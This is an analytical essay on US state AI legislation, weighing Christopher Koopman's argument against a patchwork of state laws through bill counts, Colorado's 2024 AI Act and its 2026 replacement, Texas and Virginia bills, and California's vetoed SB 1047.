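# Christopher Koopman's opposition to a patchwork of state AI laws

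## Koopman's argument and the count of state AI bills

Christopher Koopman is the chief executive of the Abundance Institute, a US nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. He opposes the growing body of state AI law, arguing that separate rules from dozens of legislatures will burden young companies far more than established ones. According to TEDAI's *Christopher Koopman* (2025), a conference biography, he earlier directed the Technology Policy Program at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and then ran the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research center at Utah State University. In 2021 Utah's governor appointed him to the state's Personal Privacy Oversight Commission, which he later chaired.

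Koopman's colleagues, above all Neil Chilson, the Institute's head of AI policy, do much of the detailed work behind its position. Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist, was previously chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and antitrust agency (*About Neil*, 2025).

### Permissionless innovation, and why states legislate

Koopman and Chilson start from permissionless innovation, the view that new technologies should be legal by default and that regulation should wait until someone has shown harm. In *Comment on Request for Information*, a submission to the federal government, Chilson and the Institute's energy policy lead asked the president to declare that the country would have a single AI regime, "light touch, permissionless, and innovator-led" (Chilson and Smith, 2025). The model for this approach is the early commercial internet. Koopman's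 December 2025 op-ed in The American Spectator, *AI is Facing Death by 50 State Regulatory Cuts*, credits American leadership online in large part to federal lawmakers who blocked state action in the 1990s. *The high price of regulating AI*, in the Washington Examiner, makes the economic argument that a general reluctance to require advance approval for new services kept the fixed costs of entry low.

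Koopman's argument combines a claim about how much AI regulation there should be with a claim about who should write it. Someone can accept one without the other. A strict federal law, for example, would end the differences between states but still conflict with permissionless innovation.

States have acted because Congress mostly hasn't. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, notes that Congress passed a narrow law in 2025 requiring platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours. But Congress had not passed a general AI framework, and attempts at federal preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law) had failed there. States also traditionally handle consumer protection, and their legislators have faced concrete pressure. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies,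 Hayden (2026) points to lawsuits over teenagers who killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. Kak and Myers-West, who direct the AI Now Institute, describe the resulting state rules as targeted and easy to administer, and reject the word "patchwork" as industry rhetoric.

### The steps of the argument

In this debate, a patchwork is a set of state laws on the same subject with different definitions, duties or deadlines. Koopman's case against it begins with the number of laws. By his count, states had passed over 160 AI laws by the end of 2025, and most states were considering more.

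The next step in the argument is that the laws impose different duties, since even a large number of identical laws would cost little to follow. Chatbot laws illustrate this. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), a review by a firm that tracks legislation for clients, lists a California law that requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the companion is artificial if they might think otherwise, keep a protocol for suicidal content, and remind minors every three hours to take a break. New York's law requires a self-harm protocol and a notice. Maine's requires only disclosure, and Utah's, which covers mental health chatbots, restricts the sale of users' data. Enforcement varies too. Hayden notes that California lets injured individuals sue, while New Hampshire leaves enforcement of its chatbot law to the state attorney general.

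A company that sells nationally has to comply with the laws of every state where it has customers. Koopman's example is Phil Salesses, co-founder of MoveAI, which uses AI to help people find and hire services when they move. Salesses told him that differing state laws "make our nationwide operation harder" and that the company spends money on state-by-state compliance, though Koopman doesn't say how much.

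The last part of Koopman's argument is that compliance costs hurt small firms most. Compliance cost is what a firm spends on learning, meeting and documenting its legal duties, and much of it is fixed. A lawyer, for example, charges about the same to read a statute whether the client has a hundred customers or a hundred million. A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue, so small firms divert money from their products, some fail, and established firms already strong in the market face fewer rivals. Koopman writes that the big technology companies are "the only ones with budgets big enough" to survive.

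His other example is Aidan Chau, who founded Maple, which makes AI phone answering for restaurants. Chau worried that a New York bill on the most capable models would reduce Maple's access to them. The feared harm would reach Maple through its suppliers, and nobody was proposing to make Maple itself file anything. A single national law with the same content would do just as much harm, so this is an objection to strict regulation, whether or not laws differ between states.

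### Chilson on competition

*The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (2025), Chilson's testimony to a House antitrust subcommittee on April 2, 2025, makes the fullest case for the claim that incumbents gain. The testimony gives his own views, not necessarily the Institute's. Most of it argues that AI is already competitive at every level, from chips to applications. Chilson cites 1,812 newly funded AI startups in a year and a leading cloud provider with only about 30% of its market. He considers overregulation the main threat to this competition.

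He gives two reasons for that. The first comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms often use political influence to shape regulation so that it keeps competitors out. The second is that legal, administrative and technical requirements impose fixed costs, which weigh more on firms with fewer resources than their rivals. Chilson told the subcommittee that conflicting state rules mean "high compliance costs that only the largest players can afford".

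The mechanisms lead to different predictions. On Stigler's account, incumbents should want the rules, but in practice large firms have often fought them. Hayden writes that Big Tech lobbyists have sought the broadest possible preemption of state AI law, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, complains about fragmentation in much the same terms as Koopman (Jones 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). OpenAI's endorsement of an Illinois bill on the most capable models is an exception. Taylor Barkley, the Institute's own director of public policy, calls the situation chaos that serves no one except the lawyers, which is hard to reconcile with Koopman's view that it directly benefits the biggest companies. The fixed-cost mechanism is consistent with all of this, because a large company can dislike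 an expense that hurts its smaller rivals more.

Chilson did not give the subcommittee a dollar figure for the cost of any state's rules. He also acknowledged that the bills range from helpful and targeted to broad and onerous, a distinction Koopman's op-ed does not make.

### An invented example

Koopman's argument depends on how much each additional state adds to a company's compliance costs. In a made-up example, a company sells in ten states and spends $100,000 to meet the first state's rules. If the other nine states require nearly the same things, each adds $10,000, and the total is $190,000. If their rules differ enough that each adds $80,000, the total is $820,000.

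| Rules the company must meet | Total cost | Share of $2 million revenue | Share of $10 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state only | $100,000 | 5% | 0.001% |
| Ten states, mostly overlapping | $190,000 | 9.5% | 0.0019% |
| Ten states, mostly different | $820,000 | 41% | 0.0082% |

Every figure in the giant's column is negligible for a company of its size. The startup would probably go out of business at the figure in the bottom row, while the one in the middle row would hurt but not close it. The burden therefore depends a good deal on how far the work done for one state also satisfies the next. In the chatbot case, a company that met California's list of requirements would have done much of the work for New York and Maine, but not for Utah's rule on data.

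In every row, the small firm's burden relative to revenue is 5,000 times the large firm's. That ratio comes from the fixed cost, not the number of states, so it would be the same under one national rulebook costing $100,000. The patchwork adds the difference between the first row and the others, which is 4.5% of the small firm's revenue in the mild case and 36% in the severe one.

The table also assumes that every law covers both companies and costs them the same. If the states exempt firms below some size, the startup would pay almost nothing beyond any legal fees to confirm its exemption. A company with $10 billion in revenue probably has many more AI products to assess, so its cost would be higher than the table shows. Whether the argument holds for a given set of laws therefore depends on how much they overlap and which firms they exempt, which a count of bills doesn't measure.

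### How many bills, and how many laws

The Institute's counts were accurate. Chilson and Smith reported more than 700 AI bills under consideration at the end of February 2025 and expected the number to pass 1,000. Chilson's count was above 900 by early April. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, put the total at a thousand on May 9. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* lists a final total of 1,208 for 2025, compared with 635 in 2024 and fewer than 200 in 2023.

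MultiState acknowledges that it defines "AI-related" broadly. Its total includes bills on study committees, education budgets, facial recognition and self-driving cars. It also includes "right to compute" laws, which limit government restrictions on using computing power, and regulatory sandboxes, which relax rules for firms testing products under supervision. Chilson and Smith recommend both to the federal government, so the headline figure includes some bills of a kind that the Institute favors.

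Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, estimated in *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"* that about 40% of the bills were not really about AI, and that about 90% of the remainder put no specific requirements on the firms that build AI systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) found 210 bills that could directly or indirectly affect private-sector AI.

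Most bills also fail to become law. In *Debunking The Deregulators*, written for the Consumer Federation of America, Winters and Weiland (2025) used a Vanderbilt University database of 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025. Governors had signed 219 of them, or 21%. Winters and Weiland also used a narrower tracker, kept by an association of privacy professionals, which lists only bills that apply to private organizations and aren't limited to one sector. Six of its 56 bills had passed. The tracker leaves out sector-specific laws, which matter to a startup selling software to hospitals, for example.

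In a count for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden found 276 state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 of them (12%), passed in twelve states, put duties specifically on developers or on deployers, the firms and people who put AI systems to use. The largest groups were laws on government's own use of AI, with related committees and task forces (85), and laws on deepfakes (82), most of which punish the person who makes or spreads the fake. Hayden sees the state laws as an emerging consensus that Congress could copy. He is not a libertarian, and he does not oppose a federal standard. He concedes that the laws don't share the same definitions, and working through definitions is a large part of a compliance department's job.

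These tallies differ. MultiState reports 145 AI laws enacted in 2025, compared with 219 in the Vanderbilt data. In its November review, it had found 136, of which 26 bound private developers or deployers. Those 26 laws came from 13 states, one more than Hayden found over three years. Which laws to count is a matter of judgment, but nobody who sorted the enacted laws by content found hundreds that bind private companies. The privacy professionals counted six under their strict test, and Hayden's three-year count, the highest, was 33. Koopman's own figure of over 160 counts laws rather than bills, but on any of these breakdowns, most such laws impose no requirements on a company like MoveAI.

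States considered more AI bills in 2026, but by midyear they had enacted slightly fewer AI laws than at the same point in 2025. Engine counted more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states by about June. Brennen (2026) counted 109 AI laws enacted in 29 states by July 1, compared with 121 in 39 states a year earlier, in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, a tally from New York University's Center on Technology Policy.

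The content of the bills may matter more than their number. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, dismissed most of the 2025 bills as harmless. By January 2026 he had changed his assessment, writing in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) that there were now too many substantive bills for him to follow, and several competing frameworks for each topic. Chatbot legislation partly supports this view. By Brennen's count, states enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of the year. Most build on the California and New York models, but they differ on age verification and parental supervision. This seems to fall between the two versions of the invented example.

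Koopman warned in December 2025 that over a dozen states might pass "vague algorithm anti-discrimination laws" the following year, but this has not happened. Brennen reported a near-total collapse of broad laws of that kind, and Colorado replaced its law, the best known of them. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have influenced what states passed, so critics such as Koopman may have helped prevent the outcome he warned about.

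### A few large states

Even when few bills are enacted, a single state law can affect companies across the country. Thierer told a House hearing in September 2025 (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*) that some states are far more aggressive than others and have more influence on national markets. Few AI companies can do without the California market. Winters and Weiland answer that states Trump won in 2024 accounted for 62% of the AI laws signed in 2025, but that figure gives a North Dakota study committee the same weight as a California mandate. Of the 26 binding laws MultiState lists, eight are from California and four are from Texas.

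This is a good reply to the claim that a handful of laws cannot matter, but it shifts the complaint away from fifty conflicting laws. According to Engine, OpenAI has described the spread of similar state laws on the most capable models as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few big states set a de facto national standard. If that happens, companies face something close to one rulebook, and complying in each additional state costs less. The remaining objections are to who wrote the rules and how strict they are. People in Ohio did not elect California's legislature, and a startup may find California's standard too burdensome.

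### What anyone has measured

There is little evidence on actual costs. The most striking figure comes from Tanenblatt (2026), *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, an opinion piece in Fortune by members of the regulatory risk team at the law firm Dentons. PerceptIn, an autonomous driving startup, budgeted $10,000 for compliance but paid more than $344,000 per deployment project, over twice its research and development costs. It has since closed. This is one company, and its business involved putting vehicles on public roads, where safety rules long predate the current wave of AI bills. Hayden's count excludes automated-vehicle laws. The figure also does not separate the cost of differences between states from the cost of regulation in general.

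Engine's *AI policy impacts startup competitiveness* cites estimates that notices, reporting and impact assessments would cost a startup tens of thousands of dollars at the outset, with further costs each year. That order of magnitude is plausible, and it would be a real expense for a company with $2 million in revenue, though far from the 41% in the worst row of the table. These figures are estimates, not records of what firms have spent. Jones, summarizing the trade association's 2026 review of state laws, says only that inconsistencies "can increase compliance costs".

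Skeptics have no better numbers. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) says that the patchwork complaint "rings hollow" because other consumer industries cope with state rules. They do, but an industry's survival reveals little about which firms paid the most to comply or how many never started. The useful figure would be how much a small company spends to comply with a second state's rules, and a tenth's, after it has complied with the first's.

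## Colorado's AI Act and the similar bill in Texas

When Chilson and Smith complained to the federal government about conflicting state rules, Colorado's AI Act was the only enacted law they cited as a bad example. The act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), was the first comprehensive state statute on AI. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on May 17, 2024, but the legislature postponed it and then replaced it before it took effect. Texas considered a similar bill but passed a very different one, and Virginia's governor vetoed a third.

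### What the 2024 act required

The act was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people because of their age, race, sex, disability or another protected trait. Because the definition included impact, a system could discriminate without anyone intending it.

Most of the duties applied only to high-risk systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. Consequential decisions were those about education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. Under the act, Maple, the restaurant phone company in Koopman's op-ed, would probably only have had to make sure callers knew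 they were talking to an AI system.

Developers of high-risk systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination. They had to give deployers documentation on training data, testing, known limitations and proper use, and post a public summary of their high-risk systems. A developer that learned its system had caused or probably caused discrimination had to tell the state attorney general and every deployer it knew of within 90 days.

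Deployers also had to take reasonable care, run a risk management program, and complete an impact assessment of each system at least once a year. They had to notify people before using the system to make a decision about them. After an adverse decision, they had to give the main reasons, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and a company that met its specific requirements would be presumed to have taken reasonable care.

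Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk management program, the impact assessments and a public statement about their systems. They still had to notify people, explain adverse decisions and hear appeals. The exemption had conditions, and it didn't cover developers, whatever their size.

### An invented startup

Suppose a company called Fernhill has 12 employees and sells software that ranks job applicants. Because employers use the rankings to decide whom to interview, the software is a high-risk system, and Fernhill is its developer. Fernhill gets no exemption for being small. It must describe its training data, its testing for bias and the software's known weaknesses, and keep a summary on its website. If a customer credibly reports that the rankings have discriminated against older applicants, Fernhill must notify the attorney general and its other customers.

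One of those customers, a hotel group with 400 employees, has every deployer duty in the act. It would probably send Fernhill a long list of questions to complete its annual assessment. Another customer, a dental practice with 30 employees, can skip the assessment. But the practice loses its exemption if it trains the software on its own hiring records, a kind of customization that Fernhill might want to sell. If Fernhill has completed its own impact assessment, the practice may also have to make it available to applicants.

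Fernhill's paperwork is a fixed cost of the kind Koopman describes. But the most demanding recurring duties applied to deployers with at least 50 employees. Colorado's act also made it less expensive to comply with several states' laws by letting deployers reuse a similar impact assessment completed under another law. It had no equivalent provision for developers' documentation.

### The case for the law

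Supporters of the act believed automated systems were already treating people unfairly. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that consumer advocates pointed to background checks, résumé screening and car insurance premiums. A job applicant who never hears back usually has no way of knowing that software ranked them low, or that it relied on wrong information. With notice, an explanation and an appeal, that person could find this out and challenge the decision.

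In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), state Senate President James Coleman said he applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing, then got the same job two weeks later when he applied as James. He supported the replacement law because he wanted to make sure that technology would not discriminate in the same way.

R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* makes the main argument against a special law, which is that existing discrimination law already applies to AI. Federal law has long covered some hiring practices that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group. But applicants who don't know that an employer used software are unlikely to bring such a case. This is a good argument for the notices and appeals, but a weaker one for the risk management programs, which applicants would never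 see.

Some supporters wanted a stricter act. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, told the Sun that the small-business exemption was "way too broad" and that enforcement was very weak. He accepted the result partly because, he said, the bill basically originated in model legislation written by a human resources technology company. Workday, a large company in that business, said it had worked with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states, but not in Colorado. Colorado's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, said Connecticut's bill had influenced his.

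Workday welcomed Colorado's act and hoped other states would align with it. Its support is some evidence for Stigler's theory about incumbents, because a startup like Fernhill would compete with Workday. But the Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, opposed the act, and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, later sued to block it.

### "No one knows how to implement"

In March 2025 Chilson and Smith wrote that Colorado had passed a law that "no one knows how to implement". They cited Polis's signing letter and a report by a state task force.

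Polis's letter was unusually critical for a governor signing a bill. According to Pluribus News, he signed "with reservations" and warned of a "complex compliance regime" with "narrow exceptions for small deployers". Kiowa County Press' *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* quotes his objection to regulating the results of AI use regardless of intent. R Street quotes his request for "a needed cohesive federal approach" that would preempt differing state burdens. This is close to Koopman's position. A year later, according to Reason Foundation, Polis supported a proposed federal moratorium on state AI regulation.

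But Polis considered the act's guardrails and long lead time adequate for him to sign it, and he urged the legislature to improve it before it took effect. He did not write that the act was impossible to implement.

Rodriguez chaired the task force, which included legislators, industry representatives and public interest advocates. Over five months it heard from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, from smaller Colorado firms and from consumer groups. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorted the proposed changes by how much members agreed on them. Members thought they could agree, given more time, on a more specific definition of consequential decisions. They firmly disagreed about the duty of care, consumers' right to appeal, the small-business exemption and the meaning of "substantial factor".

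The last of these best supports Chilson and Smith, because it helps determine which software the act covers. A company that can't tell whether its product is a substantial factor doesn't know whether most of the act's duties apply to it. Still, the task force said that the law could be clarified and improved, and that compromise was possible on many points. It did not conclude that nobody could implement the act.

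The closest match to the Institute's phrase is in a letter that Chilson and Smith didn't cite. The Colorado Technology Association, a trade group that opposed the bill, told Polis in May 2024 that for many of the requirements, "no one seems to have a good understanding" of how they would work in practice. The two documents Chilson and Smith did cite support a weaker claim, that the act was complicated and needed changes before it took effect.

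### From delay to replacement

The act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, but in a special session in August 2025 the legislature moved the date to June 30, as Werner (2024) explains in a later update to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*.

xAI then challenged the act in federal court. It argued, among other things, that key provisions were unconstitutionally vague and that the act burdened interstate commerce, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On April 24, 2026 the Justice Department moved to join the case, alleging that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Three days later a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the request of both sides (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)).

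Rodriguez's replacement bill, SB 26-189, followed on May 1. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14, so the 2024 act never took effect. The new law's duties begin on January 1, 2027.

The new law covers automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the new law's duties, and the table compares them with those of the 2024 act.

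| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Run a risk management program | Deployers, with an exemption for small ones | Dropped |
| Complete impact assessments | Deployers, with an exemption for small ones | Dropped |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
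| Give deployers technical documentation | Developers | Kept, with less detail |
| Notify people that a system is in use | Deployers | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explain an adverse decision | Deployers | Kept, with a 30-day deadline |
| Let people correct their data | Deployers | Kept |
| Offer human review | Deployers, if technically feasible | Kept, if commercially reasonable |

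Developers and deployers must also keep compliance records for three years. Until 2030 the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible and the company hasn't broken the law knowingly or repeatedly. The task force had been unable to agree whether to allow any such period.

These changes help some companies much more than others. The dental practice was already exempt from the risk management program and the impact assessments, so it saves little. The hotel group, which was not exempt, saves the most. Fernhill no longer has a duty of care or reports to file, but it still has to write documentation and tell customers about important updates. Davis Wright Tremaine lists exemptions for insurers, health care companies and others, but none based on a company's size. Critics had emphasized the harm to small firms, but the largest savings went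 to deployers with 50 or more employees.

Businesses still object to the details. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organizations asked for stronger rules.

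California's new rules on automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027. They have "vastly different thresholds" from Colorado's, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes in *A view from DC*, and apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers. A company like Fernhill could easily have duties in Colorado and none in California, but it would still need to find that out, probably by paying a lawyer.

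### Texas and Virginia

Texas state representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, introduced the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, HB 1709, just before Christmas 2024. Meyer (2025) reports in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* that critics warned it could stall American progress in AI. Like Colorado's act, the bill included a duty of reasonable care and impact assessments for high-risk systems, and it would also have banned some uses of AI. But it exempted small businesses, as defined by the federal Small Business Administration. A 12-person startup would almost certainly have qualified, so the bill is a poor example of a law that puts startups out of business, although a growing company would eventually lose the exemption.

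Koopman joined the debate on January 24, 2025 with a Houston Chronicle op-ed, "Could Texas strangle its AI boom before it starts?" The headline and date suggest that it was aimed at HB 1709, then a month old. Chilson and Smith cite the op-ed to support their statement that many other states, including some led by Republicans, were considering laws like Colorado's. They were right, which matters to the Institute's case because it shows that the threat did not come only from Democratic legislatures.

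The Texas legislature then passed a different version, HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed on June 22, 2025, and which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls this version more accommodating of innovation and less focused on AI risks. Goodwin says the rewriting began with the Republican victories in the November 2024 national elections, so the changed political climate may have mattered as much as any argument about startups.

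HB 149 dropped the general duty of care and the impact assessments. Instead, it prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as unlawful discrimination or encouraging someone to commit suicide. Disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent to discriminate. The law also created an AI council and a regulatory sandbox, and gave the state attorney general strong enforcement powers.

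Fernhill therefore doesn't have to prepare any documents in advance. If its rankings put older applicants at a disadvantage by accident, it hasn't violated HB 149. Supporters of the Colorado approach would see that as the law's main weakness, because bias in hiring software often arises unintentionally from patterns in past data. A ban on intentional discrimination does little for a person rejected by such software. They would have to rely on older discrimination law, and HB 149 would give them no right to a notice from a private employer.

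Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, another bill that would have imposed duties on developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March 2025. One of his reasons, in line with Koopman's views, was that the bill would especially burden smaller firms and startups without large legal departments.

### What to make of the retreat

The retreat from Colorado-style laws can be taken as proof that the critics were right. Rodriguez told CBS News that his 2024 act was "pretty aggressive", and only seven legislators voted against replacing it. The legislature removed the impact assessments, which R Street had said were a particular problem for small developers.

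This is good evidence that the act was too complicated, but weaker evidence about its effect on startups. The act never took effect, so nobody could observe how much compliance would cost a small company or whether any would close. Colorado's new law still requires employers that use software like Fernhill's to notify applicants and to offer rejected ones a human review where that is commercially reasonable. The change can be seen as a revision of the original policy, as the headline of PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) suggests.

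The same events can also be seen as proof that states fix their own mistakes. Colorado replaced its act before any company had to comply with it, Texas rewrote its bill before passing it, and Virginia's governor vetoed a third measure. None of this required federal preemption. Texas and Virginia acted long before the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit, and Polis asked for changes to Colorado's act the day he signed it.

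However, Colorado's final rewrite came under federal pressure. Rodriguez introduced it a week after the Justice Department moved to join the case. The process was also slow and wasteful. Companies had to plan for the act to take effect in February 2026, then June 2026, then January 2027, and startups that paid for legal advice early may have prepared for duties that no longer exist. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal against state AI laws still cited the old act after its repeal.

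On balance, the critics seem to have been right about the 2024 act, but what happened to it is a weak argument for preemption, because the states' own political process, with some help from a lawsuit, removed most of what the critics objected to.

The retreat left state laws less alike. The Colorado act and the Texas and Virginia bills had the same basic design, so a company that complied with one would have done much of the work for the others. A company that sells hiring software nationally must now follow documentation rules in Colorado, a ban on intentional discrimination in Texas and separate rules in California. Its total burden is probably lighter than it would have been under several Colorado-style laws, but the work it does to comply in one state helps less in the others.

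## California's SB 1047 and the frontier-model laws that followed

Colorado regulated AI by its use, so even a 12-person company could have duties there if its software helped decide whom to hire. California's legislature instead tried to regulate the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which only a few companies can afford to build. It passed SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws aimed at the same few companies.

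### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further on additional data, would have become the developer of a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds, and the dollar amounts would have risen with inflation.

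The bill was meant to prevent critical harms, including mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage. Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, include a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model.

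The bill also required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Employees could ask a court for an injunction if their company retaliated against them for reporting a danger, but the bill gave the public no general right to sue.

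### Newsom's veto

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), dated September 29, objects to the bill's thresholds, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it would hold large models to strict standards even for basic functions. He wanted any law to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

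Little of this resembles Koopman's argument. Newsom mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation, but he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

Some of the bill's supporters didn't believe Newsom. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the AI newsletter thezvi, pointed out that Newsom had warned of a "chilling effect" only weeks before faulting the bill for sparing smaller models. Mowshowitz suspected lobbying or presidential ambitions, though he had no direct evidence of either. He also warned that regulating AI by its use would burden small companies far more, a worry that Dean Ball shared and that Colorado's act seems to support.

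### What Koopman's colleagues argued

Koopman does not appear to have commented publicly on SB 1047. His colleagues Chilson and Barkley signed the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) in June, and Chilson also signed an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill.

The June letter was about an earlier draft, and some of its objections no longer applied to the final bill. The signers complained that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models, but the final text required reasonable care. They also objected to paying fees for a new Frontier Model Division. Earlier drafts would have created the division to issue guidance and receive developers' certifications, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank. The final bill provided for a nine-member board instead.

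Another objection survived. Because the price of computing power falls quickly, one company might spend $110 million on a model and fall under the bill, while a competitor that trained a similar model six months later for $90 million would escape it. The signers called this nonsensical. It is untidy, but because the later company is the one that escapes, the flaw would have helped challengers at the expense of incumbents.

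Chilson objects more broadly to rules from large states. In Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country*, he says state experiments work only while their effects stay inside the state: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." His main example is the California Privacy Protection Agency's rulemaking on automated decision-making technology, which he says forces companies that operate nationwide to reengineer their products. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that any comprehensive AI regulation in California would probably become the national standard because of the size of the state's market and the number of AI companies there.

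SB 1047 is a better example for Chilson's argument than the privacy agency. A company can often limit a notice or an appeal to customers in one state, although running two versions of a product costs money and some companies will change it everywhere. But a developer trains a model once and sells it across the country, so California's rules about training would have shaped what customers in Ohio could buy. This is an objection to California's influence on other states rather than to a patchwork of state laws.

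### Would it have helped incumbents?

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*. Microsoft, Google and Meta each sent lawmakers a lengthy letter (The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024)). Yet Chamber of Progress, an industry group, argued in *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024) that the bill gave the largest incumbents an advantage. People also disagreed about whether Newsom's veto helped big tech. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, thanked him for enabling small entrepreneurs rather than big tech to dominate. The nonprofit Accountable Tech called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies".

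If Stigler's theory applied here, more incumbents should have supported the bill. Koopman's fixed-cost argument doesn't need their support, but it does require small firms to pay, and nearly all of them would have faced no direct costs. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, stresses that the bill covered only systems costing over $100 million to train.

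SB 1047 could have hurt startups indirectly, through open models. The developer of an open model publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, so that anyone can download and adapt it. Engine warned in its *State Policy Update* that the bill would burden startups that build on such models as well as those that train their own. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and many startups, complained that developers would bear some responsibility for whatever other people made from their models (Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*).

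Suppose Meta spent $150 million training a model, and a startup planned to spend $200,000 adapting it to check medical bills. Under the final text, the startup would have been far below the fine-tuning threshold and had nothing to file. Meta would have needed the ability to shut down only the copies it controlled. But it would also have had to explain in its safety protocol how its tests dealt with later modifications, and it could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. Since nobody can recall published weights, Meta's lawyers might have advised against publishing them. The startup would then have had to pay for access to a closed model or use a weaker one.

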